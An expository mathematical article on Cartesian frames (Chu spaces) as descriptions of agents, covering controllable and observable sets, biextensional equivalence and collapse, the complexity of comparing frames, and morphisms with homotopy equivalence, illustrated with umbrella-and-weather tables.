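# Biextensional equivalence and coarsening: when two descriptions of an agent coincide

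## Cartesian frames: an agent as a table of options and outcomes

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of an agent as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways its environment might be, and each cell holds the world that results from that option in that environment. Two people can describe the same agent with different tables. One may count carrying an umbrella in the left hand and carrying it in the right hand as two options, while the other counts them as one. Or one may record the umbrella's colour, while the other leaves it out. Anyone who works with these tables therefore needs to know whether two different tables describe the same agent or different ones.

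Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of twelve forum posts published between 22 October and 11 November 2020. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) later presented part of the theory to philosophers. Mathematicians had already studied the same objects under the name Chu spaces. These are a special case of a construction that first appeared in Po-Hsiang Chu's appendix to a monograph by Michael Barr, according to *Coalgebras, Chu Spaces, and Representations of Physical Systems* (2009). *Big Toy Models* (2009) recounts that Yves Lafont and Thomas Streicher arrived at Chu spaces independently in 1991 and called them "games".

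### The definition

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options, E is a set of environments, and the dot is a function that takes an option a and an environment e and returns a world a·e in W. If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix. (The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt describes a Chu space in his notes as "simply a matrix over a set".) A and E may also be infinite, and either may be empty, which matters for one theorem below.

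A possible world in W is an outcome that the description distinguishes from other outcomes, so choosing W sets the level of detail. W might contain complete histories of the universe down to every particle, or only four combinations of weather and umbrella. Garrabrant and colleagues also allow its members to be utilities, which are numbers for how much somebody likes each outcome.

A Cartesian frame is laid out like a payoff matrix in game theory, but its cells hold worlds instead of payoffs. A frame therefore doesn't specify what the agent wants. It lists what the agent could do, but not what it will do or ought to do. Garrabrant leaves these out on purpose, because utilities and predictions can be added later. For example, given a utility function for the agent and one for the environment, replacing each world with its pair of utilities produces an ordinary game.

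Each row of the table is an option. Garrabrant calls a row a "possible agent" rather than an "action" or "output" because it stands for a whole way the agent can choose to be. It might be one arm movement or a conditional policy for an entire year. Someone modeling a speaker does not have to decide first whether her output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases.

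The person who draws the table chooses where the agent stops and the environment begins. Rohin Shah, who summarised the posts for his *Alignment Newsletter*, illustrates this with a sports team. If the agent is the whole team, the environment consists of the playing field and the opposing team, but if the agent is one player, the environment also includes her teammates. Both are legitimate ways to describe the same match. Each frame separates the agent from its environment as cleanly as Descartes separated soul from body, but that separation is a feature of the frame, and someone else can apply a different frame to the same worlds.

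Garrabrant is responding to the older cybernetic agent model, in which an agent and its environment exchange inputs and outputs over time across a fixed boundary. A frame has no built-in inputs, outputs or time, but he wants to recover versions of all three from the table's pattern, meaning which combinations of option and environment lead to which worlds. This also makes it important to define when two tables count as the same, because a change of notation should not create or destroy inputs or outputs derived from the pattern alone.

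A frame assumes that its agent can choose, so, as Shah points out, the formalism does not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. It models agency from the inside, for a part of the world that somebody has already decided to treat as choosing. Shah also warns that it does not include a method for finding the agents in a neural network.

### The umbrella table

Garrabrant's standard example is small enough to check by hand. A person leaves the house with an umbrella (u) or with none (n), and outside there is either rain (r) or sun (s). She chooses without knowing the weather. The set W has four members: ur, us, nr and ns, where ur is the world with an umbrella and rain, and so on for the others. The frame, which he labels C₁, looks like this:

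| C₁ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |

A property of the world is a subset of W. "It rains" is the set {ur, nr}, "she has an umbrella" is {ur, us}, and "she has an umbrella exactly when she needs one" is {ur, ns}. Since W contains four worlds, it has sixteen subsets, including the empty set and W itself.

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear in its table. For C₁, the image is all of W. If we delete row n, the image shrinks to {ur, us}. W still has four members, but no combination of option and environment produces the two worlds in which the agent goes without an umbrella.

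The dual of a frame C, written C*, swaps agent and environment by transposing the matrix, so rows become columns and columns become rows. The dual of C₁ has rain and sun as its options and the person's choices as its environment. Every notion that applies to agents therefore has a counterpart for environments, though Shah cautions that these counterparts may lack a nice philosophical reading.

### What the agent can bring about

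A set S of worlds is ensurable if some row lies wholly inside S, meaning there is an option a such that a·e is in S for every environment e. An agent with such a row can make S true without knowing what the environment is. S is preventable if some row lies wholly outside S, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In C₁ the row u consists of ur and us, and the row n consists of nr and ns. The ensurable sets are therefore {ur, us}, {nr, ns} and every set that contains either of them, which means the four sets of three worlds and W itself. Garrabrant (2020) lists all seven in the talk slides *Cartesian Frames*. Only two of them, having an umbrella and not having one, are controllable. For example, the agent can ensure {ur, us, nr}, the property "umbrella or rain", by taking the umbrella, but she can't prevent it because no row contains only ns. Adding worlds to a set therefore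 never stops it from being ensurable, but can stop it from being controllable.

Rain is neither ensurable nor preventable in C₁, since each row has one rainy cell and one sunny cell. The same is true of {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where the agent's umbrella choice matches the weather. She may well end up in one of those two worlds, but none of her options guarantees it.

If a frame has at least one column, its agent controls some set of worlds exactly when two of its rows share no world. To control a set S, the agent needs one row inside S and another outside it, and those rows cannot overlap. Conversely, if two rows share no world, the agent controls the set of worlds in the first row. Shah gives a deliberately unnatural example in which the agent is the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, while in the environment the ice sheets melt or do not. The world is Hot if both happen, Neutral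 if only one happens, and Cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure "neutral or warmer" by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent "hot" by not trapping it, but it controls nothing because both of its rows contain Neutral.

### What the agent can observe

The counterpart of an input is harder to define without smuggling in eyes and ears. Garrabrant's answer is to ask which facts an agent can condition its choice on. A set S is observable if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option a that amounts to "if S, then a₀; otherwise a₁". Spelled out, the requirement on a is that for every environment e,

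- if a·e is in S, then a·e = a₀·e;
- if a·e is not in S, then a·e = a₁·e.

The test for being in S applies to the world that a itself produces, not to the world that a₀ or a₁ would have produced. The proof below relies heavily on this detail.

By this standard, the person in C₁ cannot observe rain. Let a₀ be u and a₁ be n. The policy "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none" would be a row with ur under rain and ns under sun, and C₁ has no such row. Its only observable sets are the trivial ones, the empty set and W.

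Now let her look out of the window before she leaves. Garrabrant represents this by adding options and leaving everything else alone. The new rows are "umbrella only if rain", written u↔r, and "umbrella only if sun", written u↔s:

| C₂ | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | nr | ns |
| **u↔r** | ur | ns |
| **u↔s** | nr | us |

These four rows are all the ways to assign "umbrella" or "none" to each kind of weather. For any two of them, the row that matches the first in the rain column and the second in the sun column is also one of the four, so rain is observable in C₂. Sun is observable too, because the observable sets of any frame are closed under complements, unions and intersections. An agent that can condition on two facts can therefore condition on any combination of them formed with "and", "or" and "not". The observable sets of C₂ are the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}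 and W.

Looking out of the window also increases what she controls. The rows u↔r and u↔s have no world in common, so {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where the umbrella matches the weather, is now controllable, as is its complement {nr, us}. The two sets from before are still controllable.

Nothing in the table marks some options as basic and others as policies built out of them, and Garrabrant does not single out u and n as her real options. One could instead begin with "match the weather" and "defy the weather" as the basic options, and then u is the complicated policy that matches when it rains and defies when it is sunny.

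Shah stresses that the criterion is all or nothing, and a table with three rows shows how strict it is. Add only u↔r to C₁. She can now take an umbrella exactly when it rains, which most people would describe as seeing whether it rains. But the definition ranges over every ordered pair of options, so it also demands "none if it rains, otherwise umbrella", and that row is missing. Rain is not observable in this table. Counting the controllable and observable sets as the rows go in one at a time, always with the same two columns and the same four worlds, gives the following:

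| Options in the table | Controllable sets | Observable sets |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 16 |
| u, n | 2 | 2 |
| u, n, u↔r | 2 | 2 |
| u, n, u↔r, u↔s | 4 | 4 |

In the top row, a person who can only carry an umbrella observes everything, including the weather. This is counterintuitive, but it follows from the definition. With a single option a, both a₀ and a₁ must be a, and a already does what "if S, then a; otherwise a" requires. Observing S in Garrabrant's sense means having every policy that depends on S and can be built from the agent's options, and an agent with one option has every policy that option can generate. Adding options never reduces what an agent controls, but it can reduce what the agent observes, because each new option creates conditional policies that the agent must also have.

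### No agent observes what it controls

In the table of counts, more control sometimes goes with less observation and sometimes with more. But if a frame has at least one environment, no set of worlds is both observable and controllable in it.

The proof uses the lemma that if S is observable, then every column of the table lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it. Suppose some column e were mixed, with a₀·e outside S for some option a₀ and a₁·e inside S for some option a₁. Since S is observable, there must be an option a that copies a₀ when S holds and a₁ when it does not. If a·e is in S, then it equals a₀·e, which is outside S. If a·e is outside S, then it equals a₁·e, which is in S. Both cases are impossible, so no column is mixed. Shah compares the situation to the sentence "this sentence is false", because an agent that could settle S by its own choice, and could also condition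 that choice on S, could make S true just when it is false.

The theorem follows in one more step. If S is controllable, some row lies wholly inside S and another lies wholly outside. Every column then contains a world in S from the first row and a world outside S from the second. Every column is therefore mixed, so by the lemma S is not observable.

The proof picks a column, so the frame must have at least one environment. In a frame with options but no environments, every set is ensurable, preventable and observable at once, because each definition requires something to hold for every environment, which is trivially true when there are none.

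The converse of the lemma is false. In C₁, the rain column lies entirely inside {ur, nr} and the sun column entirely outside it, yet the person cannot observe rain. To observe a fact, an agent needs the environment to settle it completely, and also needs options that make use of it.

A similar argument applies to sets that an agent can ensure but not prevent. If S is both ensurable and observable, the ensuring row has a world from S in every column, so by the lemma every column lies wholly inside S. The image of the frame is then contained in S, so S is inevitable. Conversely, any agent with at least one option both ensures and observes every set that is inevitable in its table.

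Two more of Garrabrant's frames on the four umbrella worlds show the rule at its extremes. In the first, a bystander has a single option, and the environment has four columns, one for each world. The bystander controls nothing and observes all sixteen sets. In the second, the agent decides both the umbrella and the weather, so it has four rows, one for each world, and the environment has a single column. This agent controls the fourteen sets other than the empty set and W, and observes only those two. The two tables are transposes of each other. Garrabrant concedes that "observe" sounds wrong for both, since one would expect the all-powerful agent to know everything and the bystander to see nothing. He defends the word on the grounds that, in a theory about choices, the nearest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on. That seems fair as long as readers don't take "observable"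 to mean "known".

Under this rule, there can be facts that an agent neither observes nor controls, such as rain in C₁. An agent can also have many options but control nothing. Suppose C₂ gains a third column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, so that all four rows end in the same world m. Every pair of rows then has a world in common, so she controls nothing. She can still ensure the set {ur, us, m}, which amounts to carrying an umbrella unless the meteor comes. She also "observes" the meteor, although she never exists in the world where it hits, because every row has the same outcome in that column. Garrabrant calls this feature odd but keeps the definition.

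He also takes the rule as a first hint of time. If an agent cannot observe what it controls, the facts it observes are in some sense settled before the facts it decides, even though nothing in a frame marks one event as earlier than another. In C₂, the weather comes before the umbrella in this sense. C₁ gives no such order because she observes nothing of interest there.

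## Deleting duplicates: the biextensional test of sameness

In the umbrella example, someone who tells the left hand from the right lists three options, where C₁ has only u and n. The worlds ur, us, nr and ns don't record a hand, so two of the three rows are identical, and crossing out one of them leaves C₁. Biextensional equivalence, Garrabrant's test of sameness, applies this idea to any two tables over the same W:

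1. In each table, group the rows that agree in every column, and keep one row from each group.
2. Group the columns that agree in every row, and keep one column from each group.
3. Check whether reordering the rows and columns of one reduced table turns it into the other. If it does, the original tables are equivalent.

The names of options and environments don't matter here, but the names of worlds do, so ur has to line up with ur. In an example from *Biextensional Equivalence*, the third of Garrabrant's posts, an agent picks a colour to think about, green or red, and also decides between taking a walk and staying at home, while the environment either is safe or has bears. If the worlds include the agent's thoughts, the table has four rows, two columns and eight different worlds. If they leave the thoughts out, only four worlds remain, each "green" row duplicates a "red" one, and the table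 reduces to two rows and two columns. The two tables aren't equivalent, because they have no world in common. Getting from the first to the second requires changing W, which none of the three steps above does.

Garrabrant wants such a test because it lets him be "less realist" about options and environments and care only about differences between worlds. Anyone who thinks the choice between the left and right hand makes a real difference can record the hand in W, and then the two rows are no longer duplicates.

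### The definitions, and why the procedure works

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W. Two options a₀ and a₁ are duplicates, written a₀ ~ a₁, if a₀·e = a₁·e for every environment e. Two environments e₀ and e₁ are duplicates, written e₀ ~ e₁, if a·e₀ = a·e₁ for every option a. Let â be the set of all options that duplicate a, and ê the set of all environments that duplicate e. The biextensional collapse of C, written Ĉ, is the frame whose rows are the sets â, whose columns are the sets ê, and whose entry for â and ê is the world a·e. A frame is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows or columns.

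Two frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) are isomorphic, written C ≅ D, if one can pair off the options in A with those in B, and the environments in E with those in F, so that paired options and paired environments always produce the same world. For finite tables, this is the reordering in step 3. C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, if Ĉ ≅ D̂. (Garrabrant first defines ≃ with maps between frames, under the name "homotopy equivalence", and then proves that it comes to the same thing.)

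The definition of Ĉ fills each cell with a·e, where a and e are arbitrary members of their groups, so we need to check that a different choice gives the same world. If a₀ ~ a₁ and e₀ ~ e₁, then a₀·e₀ = a₁·e₀ because the two options agree in every column, and a₁·e₀ = a₁·e₁ because the two environments agree in every row. So the collapse is well defined. It also works for infinite tables, because the groups themselves serve as rows and columns and we don't have to choose which duplicate to keep.

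We can delete duplicate rows or duplicate columns first, and the result is the same. Suppose we delete duplicate rows first, and two columns agree on all the remaining rows. Every deleted row was a copy of a row we kept, so the two columns agreed on the deleted rows as well. Deleting duplicate rows therefore never creates a new pair of duplicate columns, and it never distinguishes columns that were duplicates. The same argument works with rows and columns exchanged, so both orders merge the same groups. One pass over the rows and one over the columns is enough, because deleting duplicate columns creates no new duplicate rows. Ĉ is therefore always biextensional.

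Up to isomorphism, each class of equivalent frames contains exactly one biextensional frame. There is at least one because Ĉ has no duplicates left to merge. It is therefore biextensional, and it is its own collapse up to the names of rows and columns, so C ≃ Ĉ. There is at most one because if D and D′ are both biextensional and D ≃ D′, then D ≅ D̂ ≅ D̂′ ≅ D′. Ĉ is also the smallest frame in its class, since every other frame there is Ĉ with some rows or columns copied.

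The collapse is older than its use for agents. Fields and Glazebrook (2018), in *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory*, take it from Pratt's 1999 work and apply it to tables whose rows are objects and whose columns are attributes. They treat two objects that share all their attributes as equivalent, and connect this to Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles. They remove the repetitions mostly to leave less information to process. Garrabrant's use is more contentious because he merges choices.

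### A pair that matches and a pair that doesn't

Here are two descriptions of the umbrella choice by people who noticed different things. The first has four options and three environments:

| D | drizzle | downpour | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella, left hand** | ur | ur | us |
| **umbrella, right hand** | ur | ur | us |
| **no umbrella, hat** | nr | nr | ns |
| **no umbrella, bareheaded** | nr | nr | ns |

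The second has three options and four environments:

| F | sun, weekday | rain, weekday | sun, weekend | rain, weekend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **no umbrella** | ns | nr | ns | nr |
| **black umbrella** | us | ur | us | ur |
| **red umbrella** | us | ur | us | ur |

In D, the two umbrella rows are identical, as are the two rows without an umbrella, and the drizzle column duplicates the downpour column. Deleting the duplicates leaves ur, us in the first row and nr, ns in the second. In F, the red umbrella row duplicates the black one and the weekend columns duplicate the weekday ones, so deleting duplicates leaves ns, nr in the first row and us, ur in the second. Swapping the two rows and then the two columns turns the second reduced table into the first. So D ≃ F, and both are equivalent to C₁.

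Having the same worlds is not enough for equivalence. In the next table the weather reacts to the person. In one environment it rains exactly if she carries an umbrella, and in the other it rains exactly if she doesn't:

| G | rain follows the umbrella | rain avoids the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us |
| **n** | ns | nr |

G contains the same four worlds as C₁, once each, and neither table has duplicate rows or columns. But ur shares a column with nr in C₁ and with ns in G. Reordering rows and columns keeps the worlds in each column together, so it cannot turn one table into the other. The frames also differ in substance, because a person in C₁ who got wet without an umbrella can truly say that it would have rained anyway, while a person in G cannot.

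### What equivalent frames have in common

Equivalent frames have the same image, since deleting a copy of a row or column never removes the last appearance of a world. They also have the same ensurable sets. A set S is ensurable if some row contains only worlds in S. Deleting a duplicate column doesn't change which worlds a row contains, and deleting a duplicate row leaves the original, which contains the same worlds. The same reasoning shows that the preventable and controllable sets match.

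Deleting duplicates also leaves the observable sets unchanged. For S to be observable, each pair of options a₀ and a₁ must have a conditional option a, and the definition puts one condition on a for each column. A duplicate column only repeats a condition, and a duplicate row only supplies a second copy of some a₀, a₁ or a.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) proves these facts by other means and gives a new definition of observability that depends on equivalence. The definition uses an operation on frames called the product. In C & D, the product of C and D, the environment chooses which table to play, and the agent must have an option ready for each. The rows of the product are therefore pairs of options, one from each table, and its columns are all the columns of both. Under the new definition, S is observable in C exactly when C is equivalent to a product C₀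 & C₁ in which every world in C₀'s table lies in S and every world in C₁'s table lies outside S.

For example, we can cut C₂, the table for the person who looks out of the window first, into a rain column and a sun column, keeping all four rows in each half. The product of the halves has 4 × 4 = 16 rows. But the rain half contains only two distinct rows, ur and nr, and the sun half only us and ns, so only four of the sixteen rows are distinct, and they are the rows of C₂. Rain is therefore observable. The definition has to use ≃ because a table with sixteen rows can't be isomorphic to a table with four. If we cut up C₁ in the same way and multiply the halves, we get four distinct rows where C₁ has two, so rain is not observable in C₁. In Garrabrant's reading, an agent that observes S splits into two agents, one that chooses what to do if S happens and one that chooses what to do otherwise.

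The operations that build larger frames from smaller ones also preserve equivalence. The duals of equivalent frames are equivalent, because duplicate rows become duplicate columns and vice versa. In the sum C ⊕ D, the counterpart of the product, the agent chooses which table to play and the environment needs a response ready for each. If C has a duplicate row or column, the sum and the product have corresponding duplicates. Replacing C with its collapse before combining it with other frames therefore gives an equivalent result.

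The converse of these facts is false. C₁ and G have the same image and the same ensurable, controllable and observable sets, but they are not equivalent. To see the difference, we have to treat the environment as the agent. The environment of C₁ controls whether it rains, while the environment of G controls whether the umbrella matches the weather.

Two frames can have the same ensurable and observable sets, even on both sides, without being equivalent. Take a guessing game in which somebody hides a coin in one of two hands, and another in which he hides it under one of three cups. The only worlds are "right" and "wrong". The first table has two rows and two columns, the second has three of each, and both have "right" along the diagonal and "wrong" everywhere else. In both games every row and every column contains both worlds, so neither the guesser nor the hider can ensure anything except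 W, and neither can observe anything except the empty set and W. But the tables have different sizes and no duplicate rows or columns to delete, so the frames are not equivalent. Comparing ensurable and observable sets is still a good way to start showing that two frames differ, because any mismatch is conclusive.

### One row, one column, or none

If an agent has only one option, each environment produces a single world, so merging duplicates leaves one column for each world in the image. The image therefore determines the reduced table. Garrabrant writes 1_S for the reduced one-row frame with image S, and describes its agent as a bystander with a promise from the environment that the world will be in S. An agent with many options is also equivalent to a bystander if all its rows are identical. For example, a spectator who can cheer, boo or sit still is equivalent to a bystander if W records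 only the score and the score doesn't depend on what the spectator does.

The frame with one column is the transpose of this. Its reduced form, ⊥_S, has one row for each world in S, and its agent can pick any world in S but none outside it. In both families, S completely determines the reduced frame. A table with one row and several columns never matches one with several rows and one column, so the families overlap only when S contains a single world, in which case full control is equivalent to no control.

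If a frame has environments but no options, its table has no rows in which two columns could differ. All its columns are therefore duplicates, and it collapses to a frame with no options and one environment, which Garrabrant calls 0. A frame with options but no environments collapses in the same way to a frame with one option and no environments, called ⊤. The frame with neither is called null. The series' list of definitions, *cartesian frames definitions*, also identifies 0 with ⊥_S and ⊤ with 1_S when S is empty, so 0 is the extreme case of full control and ⊤ is the extreme case of bystanding.

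The frames 0, ⊤ and null all have an empty image, but no two of them are equivalent. The agent of ⊤ ensures every set of worlds, while the agents of 0 and null ensure nothing because they have no options. Distinguishing these frames allows a slightly stronger form of the theorem that no agent observes what it controls, which holds for every frame not equivalent to ⊤. The earlier version unnecessarily excluded null by excluding all frames without environments.

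Garrabrant suggests not thinking of null as a real frame, because it is an exception to otherwise general statements. Usually, the agent of a sum can ensure exactly what at least one of the two agents could ensure. This fails for the sum of null and a frame with one option, one environment and one world w. Each environment of the sum is a pair of environments, one from each frame, and null has no environments. The sum therefore has one option and no environments, so its agent ensures everything.

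### The same options in a new environment

Equivalence depends on the whole table, so two agents with identical lists of options can be inequivalent because their environments differ. For example, adding the meteor column to C₂ leaves the four options unchanged, but the new column duplicates none of the existing columns. The reduced table therefore has three columns instead of two, and the frames are not equivalent.

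A new column can also pull duplicate options apart. Start with three options (umbrella in the left hand, umbrella in the right hand, no umbrella) and two environments, rain and sun. The hands are duplicates, and the table collapses to C₁. Now add an environment in which it rains and a thief snatches whatever is in her left hand:

| | rain | sun | rain and a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **umbrella, left hand** | ur | us | nr |
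| **umbrella, right hand** | ur | us | ur |
| **no umbrella** | nr | ns | nr |

The options are unchanged and no new worlds appear, but the first two rows now differ in the last column, and the reduced table has grown from two rows and two columns to three of each. So whether two options count as one depends on which environments the table includes. Whether two environments count as one also depends on the options, because a new option can separate environments that looked the same for every earlier option.

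One therefore cannot count an agent's different options before specifying its possible environments. The direction of some effects is still predictable. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent that loses a possible environment can still ensure and observe everything it could before. Adding an environment can therefore remove ensurable and observable sets but never create new ones. If the new column duplicates an existing one, these sets stay the same.

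### How hard it is to compare two tables

Merging duplicates takes little computation. Sorting the rows in dictionary order puts identical rows next to each other, and sorting the columns then does the same for them. For a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, sorting the rows takes roughly ten thousand comparisons between rows, each involving at most a thousand entries per row.

The matching step is harder. A simple method is to try every order of one table's rows, each time sorting the columns of both tables and checking whether the tables agree. Sorting the columns avoids having to try every column order too. Ten rows have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check, but twenty rows have more than two quintillion (2 × 10¹⁸).

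Better methods exist, but in the worst case the problem is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks of points and connecting lines are the same apart from the names of the points. Computer scientists have not found a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism or a proof that it is NP-complete.

Matching tables is at least as hard as matching graphs, because a graph can be written as a table with a row for each point and a column for each line. A cell is "on" if the point is an end of the line and "off" if it isn't. *Testing isomorphism between tuples of subspaces* (2021) uses the fact that matching two such tables by reordering their rows and columns is the same problem as matching the two graphs. This result doesn't yet apply to reduced frames. The columns are all different, since no two lines connect the same two points, but two rows can be the same.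 For instance, two points without any lines both have "off" in every cell.

Assuming each graph has at least two points, we can make all the rows differ by giving each graph an extra point (a hub) with a line to every other point. Each original point then has a line to the hub that no other original point has, so the original rows all differ. The hub's row differs from each of them because the hub also has lines to the other points. Adding the hubs doesn't change whether the graphs match. If the enlarged graphs match, the match can always pair hub with hub, because any other point paired with a hub must also have a line to every other point, and swapping that point with the hub in its own graph leaves the graph unchanged. Removing both hubs then leaves a match between the original graphs. Deciding whether two frames are equivalent is therefore at least as hard as graph isomorphism, even if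 W has only two worlds and neither table contains a duplicate.

Matching reduced tables is no harder than matching graphs, because we can also turn a table into a graph. The graph has a point for each row, column, cell and world, and lines connect each cell to its row, its column and its world. Markers on the points ensure that rows can match only rows, columns only columns, and each world only itself. Two reduced tables match exactly when their graphs do. *Attribute Value Reordering For Efficient Hybrid OLAP*, a paper on storing database tables efficiently, gives reductions in both directions for tables of zeros and ones.

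Game theory has a similar result. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) shows that deciding whether two games are isomorphic is exactly as hard as graph isomorphism, even for two-player zero-sum games. Isomorphic games may have utilities on different scales, so *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) first rescales all utilities to lie between 0 and 1. Frames need no rescaling because their worlds must match exactly.

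To compare many tables, one can instead put each into a standard order once and then check whether the results are identical. *Normal forms of convex lattice polytopes* (2013) does this for matrices of numbers. The algorithm finds the row that is largest when its entries are in decreasing order, puts it first, notes which columns can still be swapped without changing that row, and repeats the process with the remaining rows. When several rows tie for first place, it follows up each possibility that isn't just a relabelling of another. The method also works for frames if one first assigns each world a number.

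Many small frames are much easier to compare than the worst case. If a world occurs only once in each reduced table, the row and column containing it in one table must match the row and column containing it in the other. In C₁ every world occurs once, so we can immediately find a match or rule one out. The difficult cases are large tables in which a few worlds occur many times.

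## The same test stated with maps between frames

Garrabrant's original definition, homotopy equivalence, compares the two tables without collapsing them first. The tables are equivalent if one can translate from each to the other and back, always ending at the starting option or a duplicate of it. Garrabrant also uses these translations, called morphisms, to compare frames that are not equivalent, such as those of an agent and its subagent.

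### Morphisms

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same W. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f

for every option a in A and every environment f in F. The function g turns options of C into options of D, while h turns environments of D into environments of C. The equation requires option g(a) in environment f to lead to the same world as option a in environment h(f).

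Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The worlds are numbers for how much she likes each outcome:

| C | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that she likes at 6 in any weather. In their version the second table keeps all three kinds of weather, but suppose a forecast has also ruled out cloud:

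| D | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **seaside** | 1 | 7 |
| **highway** | 5 | 5 |
| **country road** | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from C to D in which g sends each road to the road of the same name, and h does the same for rain and sun. With two options in C and two environments in D, there are four equations to check. For example, the seaside road in sun gives 7 in both tables.

The forecast shows why h runs backward. Each column of D, restricted to the old roads, is a column of C, so h can map D's columns to C's. A function from C's columns to D's would have no match for cloud, which gives 5 on both old roads, because neither column of D does that. So g runs forward because D's agent may have options that C's agent lacks, and h runs backward because C's agent may face environments that D's agent doesn't. This example has no morphism from D to C, because the country road would have to go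 to a row containing only 6s, and C contains no 6.

Any morphism (g, h) from C to D splits into two steps through a middle table, which has C's options as rows, D's environments as columns, and the world a·h(f) in each cell. To get from C to the middle table, we drop the columns that h never uses and copy those it uses more than once. To get from the middle table to D, we merge the rows that g sends to the same place and add the rows that g never reaches. If g(a₀) = g(a₁), the equation a·h(f) = g(a)·f makes a₀ and a₁ agree in every column of the middle table, so a morphism can merge two rows only if they are identical on the columns h selects.

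It also follows that every world in row g(a) occurs in row a, so if row a lies inside a set S, row g(a) does too. Therefore, if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can.

Pratt (1998), in *Universal topology*, explains the backward function by analogy with continuous functions between topological spaces. A continuous function carries points forward and open sets backward, because the preimage of each open set in the target is open in the source. In the analogy, options are the points and environments are the open sets.

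If (g₀, h₀) is a morphism from C to D and (g₁, h₁) is a morphism from D to a third frame, their composition is a morphism from C to the third frame. It applies g₀ and then g₁ to options, and h₁ and then h₀ to environments. A morphism also remains a morphism when a coarser description merges some of the worlds, because worlds that were equal stay equal.

### Round trips that end at a duplicate

Two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) from C to D are homotopic if the mixed pair (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism. Garrabrant and colleagues borrow the word from topology, and suggest thinking of the mixed pair as a continuous deformation of one morphism into the other. For tables, the condition has a more concrete meaning. If the mixed pair is a morphism, then for every a and f,

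g₀(a)⋆f = a·h₁(f) = g₁(a)⋆f.

So g₀(a) and g₁(a) agree in every column of D, which makes them duplicates. Conversely, if g₀(a) and g₁(a) are duplicates for every a, the mixed pair satisfies the equation. Two morphisms are therefore homotopic exactly when they send each option to the same option or to duplicates. By the same argument with rows and columns exchanged, they are homotopic exactly when they send each environment to the same environment or to duplicates.

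Two morphisms between the same frames need not be homotopic. In *Biextensional Equivalence*, Garrabrant gives a table of two rows and two columns with one world on the diagonal and another off it, as in a game where the rows are guesses about which hand holds a coin and the columns are the hands. This frame has two morphisms to itself. One is the identity, and the other swaps the two rows and also swaps the two columns. They are not homotopic because the rows are not duplicates, so swapping only the rows would turn every right guess into a wrong one.

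C and D are homotopy equivalent if there are morphisms φ = (g, h) from C to D and ψ = (j, k) from D to C such that both round trips are homotopic to the identity. In terms of duplicates, this means that

- j(g(a)) is a or a duplicate of a, for every option a of C;
- g(j(b)) is b or a duplicate of b, for every option b of D.

The corresponding conditions on environments then hold automatically.

For example, the four-option umbrella table that separates drizzle from downpour can be translated into C₁ by sending both umbrella options to u and both options without an umbrella to n. The translation back sends u to "umbrella, left hand" and n to "no umbrella, hat". The round trip therefore changes "umbrella, right hand" to "umbrella, left hand", but these options are duplicates, so it passes the test. The round trip from C₁ leaves u and n unchanged.

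On the environment side, the morphism into C₁ has to send rain to either drizzle or downpour, while the morphism back sends both to rain. Either choice works for equivalence, but having to choose causes trouble later when we ask for a canonical morphism.

### Why the two definitions agree

The proof that homotopy equivalence coincides with having isomorphic collapses starts with frames that have no duplicates.

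**Lemma.** If C and D are biextensional, they are homotopy equivalent exactly when they are isomorphic.

Suppose first that C and D are isomorphic. Then there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D in which g and h are both one-to-one and onto, and their inverses form a morphism from D to C. Composing the two morphisms in either order gives the identity, so the frames are homotopy equivalent.

Now suppose they are homotopy equivalent, through φ and ψ as above. The option j(g(a)) is a or a duplicate of a, but C has no duplicate rows, so j(g(a)) = a. For the same reason, g(j(b)) = b for every option b in D. So g and j are inverses, and g pairs off the options of C with those of D. The environment conditions likewise give h(k(e)) = e and k(h(f)) = f, because neither table has duplicate columns. So h pairs off the environments, and (g, h) is an isomorphism.

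The second step is to show that every frame C is homotopy equivalent to its own collapse Ĉ. For the morphism from C to Ĉ, send each option to its group of duplicates, and translate each group of environments into some member of that group. For the morphism from Ĉ to C, send each group of options to some member of it, and translate each environment into its group. Both pairs satisfy the equation because all members of a group produce the same worlds. The round trip from Ĉ returns every group to itself. The round trip from C takes an option to its group and then to the chosen member, which is the same option or a duplicate. (If there are infinitely many groups, choosing a member from each may require the axiom of choice.)

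The last step links these results, and it needs homotopy equivalence to be transitive. It is, because morphisms preserve duplicates, a fact that *Big Toy Models* proves for all Chu spaces. If a₀ and a₁ are duplicates in C, then

g(a₀)⋆f = a₀·h(f) = a₁·h(f) = g(a₁)⋆f

for every f, so g(a₀) and g(a₁) are the same or duplicates in D. Suppose we travel from C to D, make a round trip from D to a third frame, and then return to C. The inner trip may replace an option of D with a duplicate, but the morphism back to C sends duplicates to duplicates, so we still finish at the starting option or a duplicate of it.

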